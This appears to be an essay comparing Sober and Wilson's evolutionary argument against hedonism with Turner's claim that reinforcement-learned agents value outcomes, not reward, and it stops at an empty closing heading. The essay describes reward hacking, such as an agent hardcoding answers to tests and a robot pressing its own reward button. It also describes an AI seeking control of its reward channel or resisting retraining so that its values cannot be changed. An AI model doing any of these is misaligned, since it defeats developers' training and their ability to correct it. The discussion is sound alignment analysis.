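# Does the evolutionary argument against pleasure-seeking apply to reinforcement learning?

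## Natural selection, reinforcement learning and the question of transfer

Natural selection and reinforcement learning both shape behaviour according to its results. Selection works on living populations over many generations. In reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training artificial agents, a program tries actions, receives a score for how well they went, and changes so that higher-scoring actions become more likely. In both cases, one can ask what the resulting creature or machine is trying to achieve.

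A parent who feeds a hungry child may want only for the child to be fed, or may feed the child to get the warm feeling that comes with it. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) uses the example of a robot that puts trash in a trash can and an engineer who presses a reward button each time it does. After enough presses, the robot clears up reliably, but it may be steering towards either a tidy room or presses of the button.

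As long as the outcome and the signal occur together, we can't tell from an agent's behavior which one it is pursuing. The two possibilities predict different behavior only when the agent can get one without the other, for example when a parent is offered a pill that gives the feeling of having fed their child but leaves the child hungry, or when a robot can reach its own reward button.

### Desires and what they are about

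In the long debate about whether anyone is truly altruistic, philosophers have distinguished ultimate desires from instrumental ones. A person has an ultimate desire when they want something for its own sake, and an instrumental desire when they want something only because they believe it will lead to something else they want. Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, pictures desires as a ladder with the ultimate ones at the top, which would persist even if the person stopped believing that they served any other desire. A person can have several ultimate desires, these can conflict, and an instrumental desire can become ultimate.

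Psychological hedonism is the claim that people's only ultimate desires are to gain pleasure and avoid pain. A hedonist can accept that parents want their children fed, but would say they want this only as a means to gaining their own pleasure or avoiding their own pain.

Garson then distinguishes two kinds of hedonism. Inferential hedonism, his name for the traditional view, is a thesis about the content of desires. It holds that people want things other than pleasure only because they believe those things will bring pleasure. Reinforcement hedonism is a thesis about what sustains desires. It allows that a mother may want her child's welfare for its own sake, but holds that she would soon stop wanting it if neither the child's welfare nor the thought of it ever gave her pleasure. The same distinction applies to the robot. The button presses built its habits, since that is how the engineer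 trained it. The dispute is about whether the robot aims at button presses.

An artificial agent is outcome-valuing if it has ultimate desires about states of the world, such as a clean room, and not about the reward given for them. It is a reward-seeker if it chooses actions because it expects them to be rewarded, whether it wants reward for its own sake or as a means. An agent can be both, since one that ultimately values clean rooms might seek reward for a while in order to get more of them. Talk of a robot's desires is loose. Garson leaves open how rich a mental state has to be to count as a belief or a desire, and most of what follows requires only that some results guide the agent's choices and others do not.

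### One update, in words and numbers

A policy is the trained system's mapping from situations to actions. In modern systems it is a neural network whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish. Reward is the number the training process assigns to the agent's behaviour and uses to update the agent. The grader is whatever computes that number, which may be the engineer with the button, a set of software tests or another model.

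The simplest rules for turning reward into learning are policy-gradient methods, which go back to an algorithm of 1992 called REINFORCE. The agent acts and the grader returns a reward. The training program then changes each weight in proportion to two quantities multiplied together. One is the reward minus a baseline, typically the average reward. The other is the gradient of the log-probability of the action taken, which measures how much a small increase in that weight would have raised the (logarithm of the) probability of that action. For a single action, the rule that *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) gives for a batch of samples comes down to

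$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $\eta$ is the learning rate (a small number that sets the step size), $r$ is the reward and $b$ is the baseline. $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the policy's probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$.

Suppose the robot has a single weight, $\theta$, and picks up trash it sees with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At the start $\theta$ is about −1.39, so $p$ is 0.2. Picking up earns a reward of 1 and driving past earns 0, so the average reward is 0.2, which serves as the baseline. Let the learning rate be 0.5. The gradient of the log-probability is $1-p$, or 0.8, for picking up and $-p$, or −0.2, for driving past.

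This time the robot happens to pick the trash up. The weight changes by 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) × 0.8 = 0.32, and the probability of picking up next time rises from 20% to about 26%. Had the robot driven past, the weight would have changed by 0.5 × (0 − 0.2) × (−0.2) = 0.02, and the probability of picking up would have risen to only 20.3%, because driving past did a little worse than average.

The baseline does not alter the average change. Without it, the change would be 0.40 when the robot picks up and zero when it drives past. The robot picks up a fifth of the time and drives past four fifths of the time, so the average is 0.08, the same as with the baseline. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the general result that a baseline independent of the action leaves the expected gradient unchanged and affects only its variance, or how noisy the learning is. The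 difference $r - b$ is called the advantage.

A real episode contains many actions and a real network has billions of weights, but the reward is often a single number given at the end. Credit assignment is the part of learning that determines which earlier computations or actions a reward should strengthen. The simplest form of REINFORCE gives every action in a successful episode the same credit, whether or not it helped, and only averaging over many episodes separates useful actions from idle ones. The gradient assigns credit among the weights, so a weight that could not have altered the action's probability has a gradient of zero and does not change.

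The policy gradient measures how much the probability of an action would change if a weight moved slightly, so a computation that played almost no part in the choice can still receive a large update. Reward therefore does not always strengthen the thoughts that led to the action. Turner's essay originally said roughly that it does, and he corrected this in November 2022.

### Where the reward goes

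In the formula, the reward multiplies the gradient but is not an input to $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, which takes in only the situation. The robot in the example needs to detect trash, but the update is the same even if it cannot detect the button, remember earlier presses or form any notion of reward. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes a similarly simple case with a language model. The model receives a question about finding a path through a graph and writes its final answer inside a marked box. A short program extracts the answer, compares it with the true path and sends the result to the training program rather than to the model. A designer can choose to include past rewards in what the agent observes, and an agent may learn about its grader in other ways, but the update does not depend on either.

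The standard reinforcement learning textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, describes an agent as "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives", a passage that Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) quote in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. This is a fair description of the learning process as a whole, since updates increase expected reward on average. But as a description of the trained policy's goal, it assumes that the policy seeks reward, which is the question at issue. *Three Dogmas* also discusses the "reward hypothesis", which holds that all goals can be well thought of as the maximisation of a reward signal. This hypothesis concerns what designers can express with a reward function, and it could be true even if no trained agent ever cared about reward.

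Reinforcement learning researchers also distinguish model-free agents, which act from learned habits or values, from model-based agents, which predict the results of possible actions and choose by those predictions. Abel and colleagues concede that the field struggles to define either family precisely. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) states that policy-gradient methods typically work without learning an explicit model of the environment.

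### How developers train language models

The agents most people now have in mind are language models, which are trained in two broad phases. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Post-training then turns the network into an assistant or an agent, and much of post-training is reinforcement learning. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes pretraining on web text, other datasets and synthetic data, followed by "substantial post-training and fine-tuning". According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's reasoning models learned through reinforcement learning to think at length before they answer. Developers of open models give more detail. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as the third stage of post-training, using roughly 100,000 prompts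 in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat.

The vocabulary of reinforcement learning applies directly to language models. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes the model as the policy, the text so far as the situation, and the next token as the action. An episode is usually one complete response or, for an agent, a whole session of tool use. The baseline is often the average reward over several responses to the same prompt, so a response is reinforced only if its reward is above that average.

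For mathematics and code, a program can grade an answer by checking it against a known solution or running tests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, and developers usually train a reward model to predict their preferences. For open-ended work, a language model scores the response against a rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) describes one common scheme, in which each criterion has a weight, which is negative for faults. The grader decides which criteria the response meets, and the reward is the sum of their weights divided by the sum of all the positive weights in the rubric. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for asking about current medication and −4 for inventing a dosage. A response that advises emergency care and invents a dosage gets (5 − 4)/8, or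 0.125.

No such grader is perfect. Plesner and colleagues treat human annotators and models alike as approximations of an unattainable "oracle", but they found that developers have good reason to accept imperfect graders. In their cost test, grading a thousand tasks cost 45 cents with the small open model Gemma 4 26B and $133 with Claude Opus 4.6, the reference grader. Models trained on Gemma's grades came within about one point, on average, of the best result from any grader they tried. Reward therefore routinely differs from the outcome developers wanted, though mostly by small amounts.

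Two kinds of behaviour exploit that gap. Specification gaming means earning reward through an unintended solution, as when a coding agent hardcodes the answers to the tests. Wireheading means acting on the reward signal instead of doing what the signal was meant to reward, as the robot would if it pressed its own button.

### Natural selection in the same terms

In the robot's training, the actions it happens to take vary, the grader scores each episode, and the resulting changes to the weights persist. In natural selection, the members of a population vary in their heritable traits, including whatever in their brains moves them to look after their young. Their score is the number of offspring they leave, and the traits of those who leave more become more common in the next generation. In biology, fitness means expected reproductive success. When applied to motives in training, it means how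 far the behaviour a motive causes leads training to strengthen that motive.

Even the arithmetic has a family resemblance. If parents pass a trait on faithfully, and a share $q$ of the population has it, then in one generation the share changes by

$$\Delta q = q\,\frac{w - \bar{w}}{\bar{w}}$$

where $w$ is the average number of offspring of those with the trait and $\bar{w}$ is the average for everybody. Say that 20% of parents carry a trait that makes them more attentive, and that they leave 1.1 offspring each where the others leave 1.0. The population average is 1.02, and the share with the trait rises from 20% to about 21.6%. Fitness minus average fitness stands where reward minus baseline stood in the robot's update. And just as the robot needs no notion of reward, the parents need no notion of fitness.

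### The question of transfer

Elliott Sober, a philosopher, and David Sloan Wilson, a biologist, argued in *Unto Others* (1998) that natural selection is more likely to have given parents an ultimate desire for their children's welfare than a desire for the pleasure of looking after them. Turner reached a similar-sounding conclusion about machines, that trained agents will not primarily value reward. The question of transfer is whether Sober and Wilson's reasoning, applied to training instead of selection, supports a conclusion like Turner's, that reinforcement learning will tend to produce outcome-valuing agents rather than reward-seekers.

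The answer depends on four disputed points. First, writers disagree about what in training corresponds to pleasure, because reward could correspond to either pleasure or fitness. Second, they disagree about what an agent knows about reward while it is learning, and so about whether it has a desire for reward that training could strengthen. Third, some agents may plan by predicting reward, and it is unclear whether an argument about parents applies to them. Fourth, natural selection acts on whole organisms according to their offspring, while a gradient adjusts each weight separately, so the two processes may differ in how finely they separate motives.

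## The evolutionary argument against pleasure-seeking

Sober and Wilson thought that neither philosophers' arguments nor psychologists' experiments had settled whether hedonism is true. In chapter 10 of *Unto Others*, they therefore asked which kind of motive natural selection was more likely to have produced. They called their argument provisional, and its conclusion is only about what is probable.

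Biologists and philosophers use the word "altruism" for different things. In biology, behaviour is altruistic if it lowers an organism's own fitness and raises another's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, an organism can be altruistic in this sense without having a mind. Psychological altruism means having an ultimate desire for someone else's well-being. A parent who feeds her own child is usually not an altruist in the biological sense, because she is helping to pass on her own genes, but she may well be one in the psychological sense. Stephen Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, approves of Sober and Wilson's choice of parental care because it lets them discuss motives without first showing that self-sacrifice can evolve.

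Sober and Wilson chose to argue against hedonism because they thought it was the hardest version of egoism to refute. Egoism is the view that all ultimate desires are self-interested. Other versions allow ultimate desires for wealth, power or survival.

### Detecting oxygen or detecting depth

The reasoning is easiest to follow in an organism with no desires. Sober and Wilson consider a marine bacterium that has to avoid oxygen. Where it lives, oxygen is usually plentiful near the surface and scarce further down. The bacterium could therefore stay safe by detecting oxygen and swimming away from it, or by detecting depth and swimming down.

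Which device natural selection will favour depends on availability, reliability and efficiency. A device can spread only if it first arose in some ancestor, so an oxygen detector that never arose cannot be selected, however useful it would have been. Reliability is how often the device produces the right behaviour. Efficiency depends on how much energy and other resources the organism needs to build and run the device. A depth detector that used little energy could be favoured over a slightly more reliable oxygen detector that used a lot. If the two devices are equally available and equally efficient, selection will favour the more reliable one.

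Sober and Wilson's Direct/Indirect Asymmetry Principle holds that, under three conditions, detecting what matters for fitness is more reliable than detecting something merely correlated with it.

The first condition is that depth and oxygen are imperfectly correlated. A storm may mix the water and carry oxygen down, and then the depth detector sends the bacterium into danger. If the correlation were perfect, the two devices would always produce the same behaviour, and selection could not favour either for its reliability.

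The second condition is that the detectors detect their own targets equally well. Suppose depth and oxygen agree 95% of the time. A depth detector that is right about depth 99% of the time will be right about oxygen roughly 94% of the time, which is much better than a crude oxygen detector that is right 80% of the time.

Finally, oxygen must screen off depth from fitness. This means that once we know how much oxygen there is around the bacterium, its depth tells us nothing more about its prospects:

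$$\Pr(\text{survival} \mid \text{oxygen}, \text{depth}) = \Pr(\text{survival} \mid \text{oxygen})$$

Suppose the bacterium has a 90% chance of surviving the day in oxygen-poor water and a 40% chance in oxygen-rich water, whatever its depth. Then depth is useful only as a clue to oxygen. But if predators also gathered near the surface, swimming down would help the bacterium avoid them, regardless of oxygen. An oxygen detector would miss that benefit, and the principle would no longer apply.

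When the conditions hold, the size of the advantage follows from a little arithmetic. Let $a$ be the accuracy of each detector and $c$ the share of occasions on which depth and oxygen agree. Assume that a detector is no more likely to err when they disagree. The oxygen detector is right with probability $a$. The depth detector leads to the right behaviour if it reads depth correctly and depth agrees with oxygen, or if it misreads depth on an occasion when they disagree, so that the two errors cancel. The difference is

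$$a - \big[ac + (1-a)(1-c)\big] = (1-c)(2a-1)$$

This is positive whenever the correlation is imperfect ($c<1$) and the detectors do better than chance ($a>\tfrac{1}{2}$).

A bacterium might also have both detectors. According to the Two-is-Better-than-One Principle, two devices controlling a behaviour are more reliable than either alone if each makes the right behaviour more likely, they work at least partly independently, and they do not interfere with each other. Some real aquatic bacteria combine two kinds of information in this way. Chains of magnetic crystals align them with the Earth's magnetic field, which slopes downwards in most places, and an oxygen sense determines which way they swim along it.

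### From oxygen to children

In parental care, the child's need corresponds to oxygen and the parent's own pleasure or pain to depth. Helping the child when it needs help raises the parent's fitness, while the parent's feelings only indicate whether help is needed. Sober and Wilson ask whether selection would have made parents respond to the need itself, through an ultimate desire for the child's welfare, or to their own feelings.

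They judge the two designs to be about equal in availability and efficiency, so the comparison depends on reliability. Garson explains that both designs use the same machinery of beliefs and desires and differ only in what the desires are about, so representing someone else eating ice cream should take no more energy than representing oneself eating it. How genes could specify a desire about a child's welfare is a separate difficulty.

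Sober and Wilson only sketch how their two kinds of parent would work, so Stich fills in the details. In each of his versions, the parent sees that her child needs help, works out the best way to help, and comes to want to do it. The versions differ in where the desire to help comes from.

| | Altruist | Hedonist avoiding future pain | Hedonist relieving present pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimate desire | To do what will most help the child | To have as much pleasure and as little pain as possible | To have as much pleasure and as little pain as possible |
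| Extra belief needed | None | If I don't help, I will feel bad | If I feel bad because my child needs help, helping will stop it |
| Feeling needed before acting | None | None | Distress, which the parent must notice and connect with the child's need |

Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Suppose the altruist judges correctly whether her child needs help on 95% of occasions. The hedonist goes by whether she expects helping to bring her pleasure, and she is equally good at that, so she is right about her pleasure 95% of the time. But her pleasure tracks the child's need on only 90% of occasions. Sometimes the child is ill at four in the morning and there is no pleasure in getting up, and sometimes it is delightful to fuss over a child who would be better off asleep. The hedonist therefore does the right thing with probability

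$$0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.86$$

In a thousand occasions, the altruist makes 50 mistakes and the hedonist makes 140. If pleasure tracked need 99% of the time, the gap would shrink from nine percentage points to just under one.

A hedonist parent could be more reliable than an altruist, but only if her pleasure tracked her child's need by some route that bypassed her own judgement of it. People may know their own feelings better than they know what a crying baby wants. If the altruist were right about the child only 90% of the time, while the hedonist was right about her pleasure 99% of the time and pleasure tracked need 98% of the time, the hedonist would be right about the child about 97% of the time. But Sober and Wilson's hedonist has no such route. She feels pain because she believes that her child is doing badly, so she inherits any mistake in that belief and adds mistakes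 when her feeling doesn't match it. If her belief is right 95% of the time and her feeling matches it 90% of the time, she is again right 86% of the time, and improving the match between feeling and belief can at best make her as reliable as the altruist.

Sober and Wilson add that the feelings must be both well timed and strong enough. Seeing a child thrive has to be more pleasant than eating chocolate ice cream, or the parent will choose the ice cream. They suggest that getting this right "may require some tricky engineering".

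Stich doubts that either problem would have been much of an obstacle to natural selection. Fear also depends on a strong link between belief and feeling, since a tiger on the path must cause far more fear than the thought of stubbing a toe while running away. Selection could have given people an ultimate desire to take protective action whenever they believed they were in danger, but it produced fear instead. Stich also credits the philosopher Edouard Machery with the point that an altruist has other ultimate desires too, so selection would have to make the desire for the child's welfare usually outweigh them.

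Machery's point seems right, and it greatly weakens the argument from strength. The comparison with fear is less damaging. Fear can make someone run even if they are not running in order to stop feeling afraid. Similarly, distress could draw a parent's attention to a child whose welfare she wanted for its own sake. The fact that behaviour has often evolved to be controlled by feelings is therefore compatible with both kinds of parent. It does show that an imperfect link between belief and feeling can survive selection, so the nine-point gap in the example is not enough to settle the matter.

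### Why the conclusion is pluralism

So far the comparison has been between a parent with only the altruistic desire and one with only the hedonistic desire. Sober and Wilson prefer a design with both desires, which they call pluralism. They apply the Two-is-Better-than-One Principle to this design.

Suppose a parent has correctly seen that her child needs help. Her desire for the child's welfare would be enough to make her act 95% of the time, and her desire to feel better would be enough 90% of the time. If the two desires fail independently, she fails to help only when both fail, which is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of the time. A pure altruist would fail ten times as often, and a pure hedonist twenty times as often.

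This calculation rests on assumptions that favor pluralism. Exhaustion may weaken both motives at once, in which case the second adds little. Having two motives also makes a parent more likely to help when no help is needed, so it is an advantage only if unnecessary help reduces fitness much less than neglect does, as is probably true with infants. The benefit of a second pathway must also justify the resources needed to maintain it. Sober and Wilson compare it to the backup systems that engineers build into a space shuttle, but Stich replies that engineers and natural selection both leave vital systems without backups, including the human heart and liver. He says Sober and Wilson give no reason to think that a backup for parental care would be worth the resources it requires.

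Stich's reply leaves it uncertain whether pluralism has an advantage over pure altruism. But it does not support pure hedonism, because if parents could have only one motive, the Direct/Indirect Asymmetry Principle would still favour the desire for the child's welfare. Adding pleasure as a second motive may also require few extra resources, since parents already need the capacity for pleasure and pain for other purposes, such as eating and avoiding injury.

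Sober and Wilson therefore conclude that natural selection "is unlikely to have given us purely egoistic motives". This is compatible with parents having an ultimate desire for pleasure, and with that desire playing a large part in how they look after their children. A parent who sometimes plays with her children purely for enjoyment fits the conclusion, provided that she also wants them to do well for its own sake. The argument also doesn't determine which desire would win if the two conflicted. A pluralist parent offered a pill that gave her the feeling of having fed her child would have a reason to take it and a reason to feed the child first. Predicting what she would do requires knowing the strengths of her desires, which can't be derived from either principle.

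### How a hedonist could stop caring

The reliability argument that Stich takes most seriously is that an instrumental desire can weaken with experience. A hedonist looks after her child because she believes it will make her feel better. If it does not, and she learns from experience, she will be less inclined to do it next time. Sober and Wilson say her desire to help would survive only if she were "trapped by an unalterable illusion".

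Stich thinks this doesn't quite follow. A hedonist who helps and still feels bad may conclude that she helped in the wrong way, for example by warming milk when the child wanted a blanket. She would then revise her belief about what the child wanted and keep her belief that helping brings relief. But he agrees that the belief about relief is vulnerable. Because it is empirical, a parent could lose it through bad luck, misleading evidence or a mistaken theory about her own happiness.

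Losing this belief would also be much worse than the mismatches in the earlier example. A parent whose pleasure tracks her child's need 90% of the time still does a fairly good job. A hedonist who no longer believes that helping will make her feel better has no reason to help and would do so only by accident, while an altruist doesn't need that belief to help. If the hedonist had a 1% chance of losing the belief in any year, the chance that she would lose it before her child turned 18 would be about 17%.

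The argument relies on ordinary assumptions about how beliefs and desires work, such as that people stop wanting a means when they stop believing it will get them what they want. In *Psychological and Evolutionary Evidence for Altruism*, Rosas (2002) finds that the social psychology experiments on altruism, which Sober and Wilson had rejected as evidence, rely on the same patterns of inference. He thinks it is confused to accept the evolutionary argument while rejecting the experiments. If he is right, the evolutionary argument may still be good, but it is not the independent way to settle the debate that Sober and Wilson were looking for.

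### A belief that evidence cannot dislodge

Stich calls this argument powerful and original, but he thinks a hedonist can escape it. Some belief-like states, which he calls sub-doxastic, do not respond to evidence in the usual way. On Noam Chomsky's account of language, for example, speakers follow grammatical rules that they cannot inspect, and someone with a mistaken theory of those rules still speaks just as before. Suppose "if I don't help my child, I will feel bad" were a state of this kind. The parent would still want to help only as a means of avoiding pain, but no disappointment could remove the desire. She would help as reliably as an altruist, so selection would not favor one over the other. Stich concludes only that the argument does not rule out the possibility that parents are hedonists.

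Garson replies that the fixed belief reduces the difference in reliability but doesn't eliminate it. Stich's parent needs a desire for pleasure, the fixed belief and the resulting desire to help, while the altruist needs only a desire for the child's welfare. Each extra part can fail, for instance if a mutation prevents the belief from forming. Even a small difference can matter over evolutionary time, since a faithfully inherited trait that gives its bearers 0.1% more offspring will go from 1% to 99% of a population in about 9,200 generations. However, the number of parts is only a rough guide to reliability, because one part may be more likely to fail than three others together.

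In *Altruism, Egoism, or Neither?* (2013), Armin Schulz describes the debate as at an impasse, because egoistic minds can evolve to behave as altruistic ones do. In *Altruism, egoism, or neither* (2016), he argues instead from cognitive efficiency, where Sober and Wilson had seen a tie, and concludes that organisms often face pressure to move away from purely egoistic motivation. This conclusion is weaker than Sober and Wilson's, since an organism that moves away from egoism might help by reflex, with no ultimate desire for anyone's welfare.

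### What a parallel argument would need

Sober and Wilson argue that natural selection could favour a desire for a child's welfare, but parents might also learn such a desire. Piccinini and Schulz, in *The Evolution of Psychological Altruism*, argue that an unlearned desire to help is adaptive when helping is reliably advantageous from one generation to the next, and that a learned one is adaptive when individuals can learn whom it is advantageous to help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they also hold that learning from reward, which even sea slugs can do, can produce ultimate desires for the well-being of others. They count these desires as altruistic, but call them "nonclassical" because the individual has them only as a result of having benefited from them.

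Such cases show that learning can produce ultimate desires for things other than pleasure, but not that it tends to. Showing that it tends to would require an argument like Sober and Wilson's about learning itself. The argument would have to keep the following assumptions, with training in place of natural selection.

- Both motives are available. The process has to encounter some individuals, or some versions of an agent, that want the outcome and others that want the pleasure or its counterpart.
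- The motives cost about the same to build and maintain, so that reliability can decide between them.
- The outcome and its correlate come apart while selection or training is still going on. Differences that appear only afterwards can't affect which motive it favours.
- Individuals detect the outcome about as well as they detect the correlate.
- Fitness depends on the outcome, and once the outcome is fixed, the correlate makes no further difference to fitness.
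- An individual that pursues the outcome only as a means can lose the belief that connects it with what it ultimately wants, or has some other weak point that an individual with the direct desire lacks.
- The resulting differences in behaviour are large enough, or the process runs for long enough, for the more reliable motive to spread.
- For the step to pluralism, the two motives fail at least partly independently, do not obstruct each other, and together are worth the cost of keeping both.

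## The view that trained agents will value outcomes, not reward

Alex Turner, who wrote his PhD on the theory of reinforcement learning, started from what a reward does to a network and asked which motives that process is likely to build, rather than comparing the reliability of two motives. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he claims that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, meaning reinforcement learning with neural networks, will not come to value reward "intrinsically and primarily". He also claims that a reward function is not a statement of how good different outcomes are. For example, designers often give a robot a little extra reward for moving towards a piece of trash, a technique called reward shaping, but they don't think that moving towards trash is good in itself. A note Turner added in 2023 restricts the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods.

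Turner was writing against people who thought that trained agents pursue reward more or less by definition, a view he says he held himself during his PhD. In a later comment on the essay, he describes challenging the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio over a slide at an alignment workshop. Another reader suggested that Bengio may only have meant that training searches for policies with high reward, which Turner does not dispute. Turner replied that he was pretty sure Bengio meant that the trained policies themselves pursue reward.

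### Reward without the task, or the task without reward

Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets lots of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. The cleaning robot is a reward optimizer if it prefers a filthy room where someone presses the reward button to a clean room where nobody does.

This definition concerns only what the agent chooses, so a robot that rolled over to its button out of habit would satisfy it. That robot would not be a reward-seeker, because a reward-seeker has to expect reward and act for that reason. A reward-seeker can also fail to satisfy the definition. For example, a robot that collects reward only because it expects the engineer to scrap low-scoring robots is a reward-seeker, but it would ignore a button press that had no bearing on its survival.

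The word "primarily" leaves room for other motives, and Turner expects generally intelligent agents to have weaker, secondary values concerning reward, as he thinks many people do. He concedes in a footnote that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were really hungry, though he adds that he doesn't know how pleasure relates to the brain's reward signals. His position is therefore closer to Sober and Wilson's pluralism than his title suggests, although, unlike them, he ranks the two motives.

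### What an update has to work with

Turner gives the example of someone eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and credit assignment then strengthens what led to the reward, such as the thought that the pizza shop is nearby, the routine for taking out a wallet and the impulse to lift the slice. These thoughts are about pizza, shops and friends. If the person had also been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, credit assignment would have strengthened that thought too, and after enough repetitions they might eat for the sake of reward. Turner accepts that this can happen, but he thinks an agent becomes a reward optimizer most directly if it already makes decisions for the sake of reward, and that early in training its decisions are about things like trash or mazes.

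Since Turner's correction of November 2022, the argument can no longer rely on a rule that reward strengthens whatever thoughts came before it. It can still rely on a weaker claim, that a network most easily learns things that fit the concepts it already has. In Turner's example, if a bear frightens an animal that already runs from wolves, the animal can readily learn to run from large furry animals in general.

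An agent also needs concepts that help it choose. A robot learning to get through mazes, for example, has to distinguish exits from walls, because turning right earns a reward only if the exit is on the right. A prediction of reward could also guide the robot, but it would still need the concept of an exit, because it would have to work out that prediction from the exit's position.

The trash robot shows how much depends on what the agent is already thinking. Give it two weights in place of one, so that its probability of picking up is

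$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_T T + \theta_R R)}}$$

where $T$ is 1 if the robot detects trash and $R$ is 1 if it expects a reward for picking it up. At the start $\theta_T$ is −1.39 and $\theta_R$ is 0, so $p$ is again 0.2 when there is trash in view. When the robot picks some up and the engineer presses the button, $\theta_T$ rises by 0.32, as before, and $\theta_R$ changes by

$$0.5 \times (1-0.2) \times 0.8 \times R = 0.32\,R$$

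A robot with no expectations about reward has $R = 0$, and $\theta_R$ stays at zero no matter how often the engineer presses. If the robot expects a reward, pressing raises both weights equally. Turner has since withdrawn the assumption that language models begin reinforcement learning with no knowledge of reward.

In 2022 Turner gave another reply to the question of why an early agent wouldn't put trash away because it expected a reward. If the room is blue, the agent could equally well put trash away because it expected this to make the wall blue, and Turner saw no reason to take one possibility more seriously than the other. An expectation about blue walls would indeed gain 0.32 in the example. But the two expectations are no longer equally useful once training moves to a green room, where the one about blue walls is useless and an accurate expectation of reward is as useful as before.

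Turner partly grants this. If an agent trains on a broad range of tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, every task may strengthen thoughts about reward, while only mazes strengthen thoughts about mazes. With ten equally common tasks, thoughts about reward could be strengthened in ten times as many episodes as thoughts specific to one task. He answers that the same training selects just as hard for agents that simply do the rewarded activities, but whether it does depends on the grader.

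### Why a robot would leave its button alone

A robot with a settled habit of clearing up might discover its own reward button and work out that pressing it triggers an update that makes it more likely to press the button again. Turner asks why the robot would want that. He proposes replacing the word "reward", which suggests pleasure, with "cognition-updater". Described that way, the button has no obvious appeal to a robot that has never cared about updates.

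The robot also has a reason to stay away from the button. Suppose it expects to clean 1,000 rooms over its working life. A single press takes a few seconds and doesn't reduce that number, but the robot predicts that the habit will grow until it spends two fifths of its time at the button. Pressing would therefore lead to 600 clean rooms instead of 1,000. Its later self might be content with that, but the robot is deciding now, and it now values clean rooms. Turner thinks that most goals an agent might have acquired would give it the same reason to refuse. He also thinks this is why people usually don't wirehead. For example, someone who cares about dogs doesn't want to become a person who has stopped caring about them.

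The argument applies only to a fairly sophisticated robot, one that already values clean rooms and can foresee what an update will do to it. Before that point, pressing the button by chance during exploration would make further presses more likely. Turner advises keeping the button away from the agent until it can predict the effects of pressing it. This is sensible advice for designers, but it doesn't describe how training works. It is also hard to follow when the grader is a faulty set of tests, because each fault the agent meets gives it a way to get reward without doing the task.

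The reasoning also doesn't favour clean rooms in particular. A robot that already cared most about button presses would have the same reason to resist training that taught it to care about rooms. The argument makes it unlikely that a robot that already cares about rooms will later switch to valuing reward, but Turner needs his account of updates to show that values about rooms come first. A robot that doesn't press the button isn't necessarily harmless. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped to shape the essay, remarks that an AI would probably want control of the button anyway, so that nobody could use it to change the AI's values.

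Some theorems about reinforcement learning seem to imply that a trained agent will press the button. They guarantee that, under certain conditions, learning ends in a policy that is optimal for the reward function, and if pressing the button brings the most reward, the optimal policy presses it. Turner discusses value iteration, an algorithm that estimates the value of every state the agent could be in and repeatedly updates each estimate using those of neighbouring states. If one state is worth 100 and value shrinks by a tenth with each step away from it, a state ten steps away is worth 100 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 35. An agent that could get only 20 by staying put will therefore head for the distant state. If that state contains a very rewarding drug, the algorithm will send the agent there to take it, even across the world.

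But the guarantee depends on revising the estimate for every state, and a real agent learns only from the states it visits. An agent that tried everything once would soon destroy itself. If the robot never presses its button, it never receives the update that would teach it to. Turner concludes that the theorems don't apply to real agents "even in spirit", which is too strong for cases where an agent comes across the grader's mistakes during its normal work.

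### Two arguments from evolution

Turner uses evolution as a counterexample to the common argument that training selects agents for getting reward and so should produce agents that want reward. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Yet hardly anyone tries to get as many copies of their genes as possible into the next generation, so selecting for something does not guarantee creatures that want it.

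A single counterexample can refute a general rule, but it doesn't show that reward-seeking is improbable. Turner similarly concedes that the selection argument would be too weak on its own even if reinforcement learning did produce reward optimizers. The rule may also be roughly right even though it is strictly false, since many people want things close to fitness, such as thriving grandchildren.

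Sober and Wilson use evolution to compare two motives for the same behaviour, neither of which is a desire for fitness. If their argument works, it shows that one motive is more probable than the other, whereas Turner's counterexample doesn't rank motives by probability.

Either argument could succeed while the other failed. If everyone were a hedonist, Sober and Wilson's conclusion would be false, but Turner's counterexample would stand, because pleasure is not genetic fitness either. If people had evolved to want copies of their genes above everything else, Turner's counterexample would fail, but the Direct/Indirect Asymmetry Principle would still hold, since nothing is more direct than detecting fitness itself. One likely reason selection never produced such people is that this desire was unavailable to our ancestors, who had no concept of a gene.

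The two arguments therefore do not support each other. A trained agent may well have a concept of reward. If reward corresponds to fitness, as in Turner's counterexample, the principle that favours valuing children over pleasure could also favour valuing reward over clean rooms.

### Selecting for whatever comes with reward

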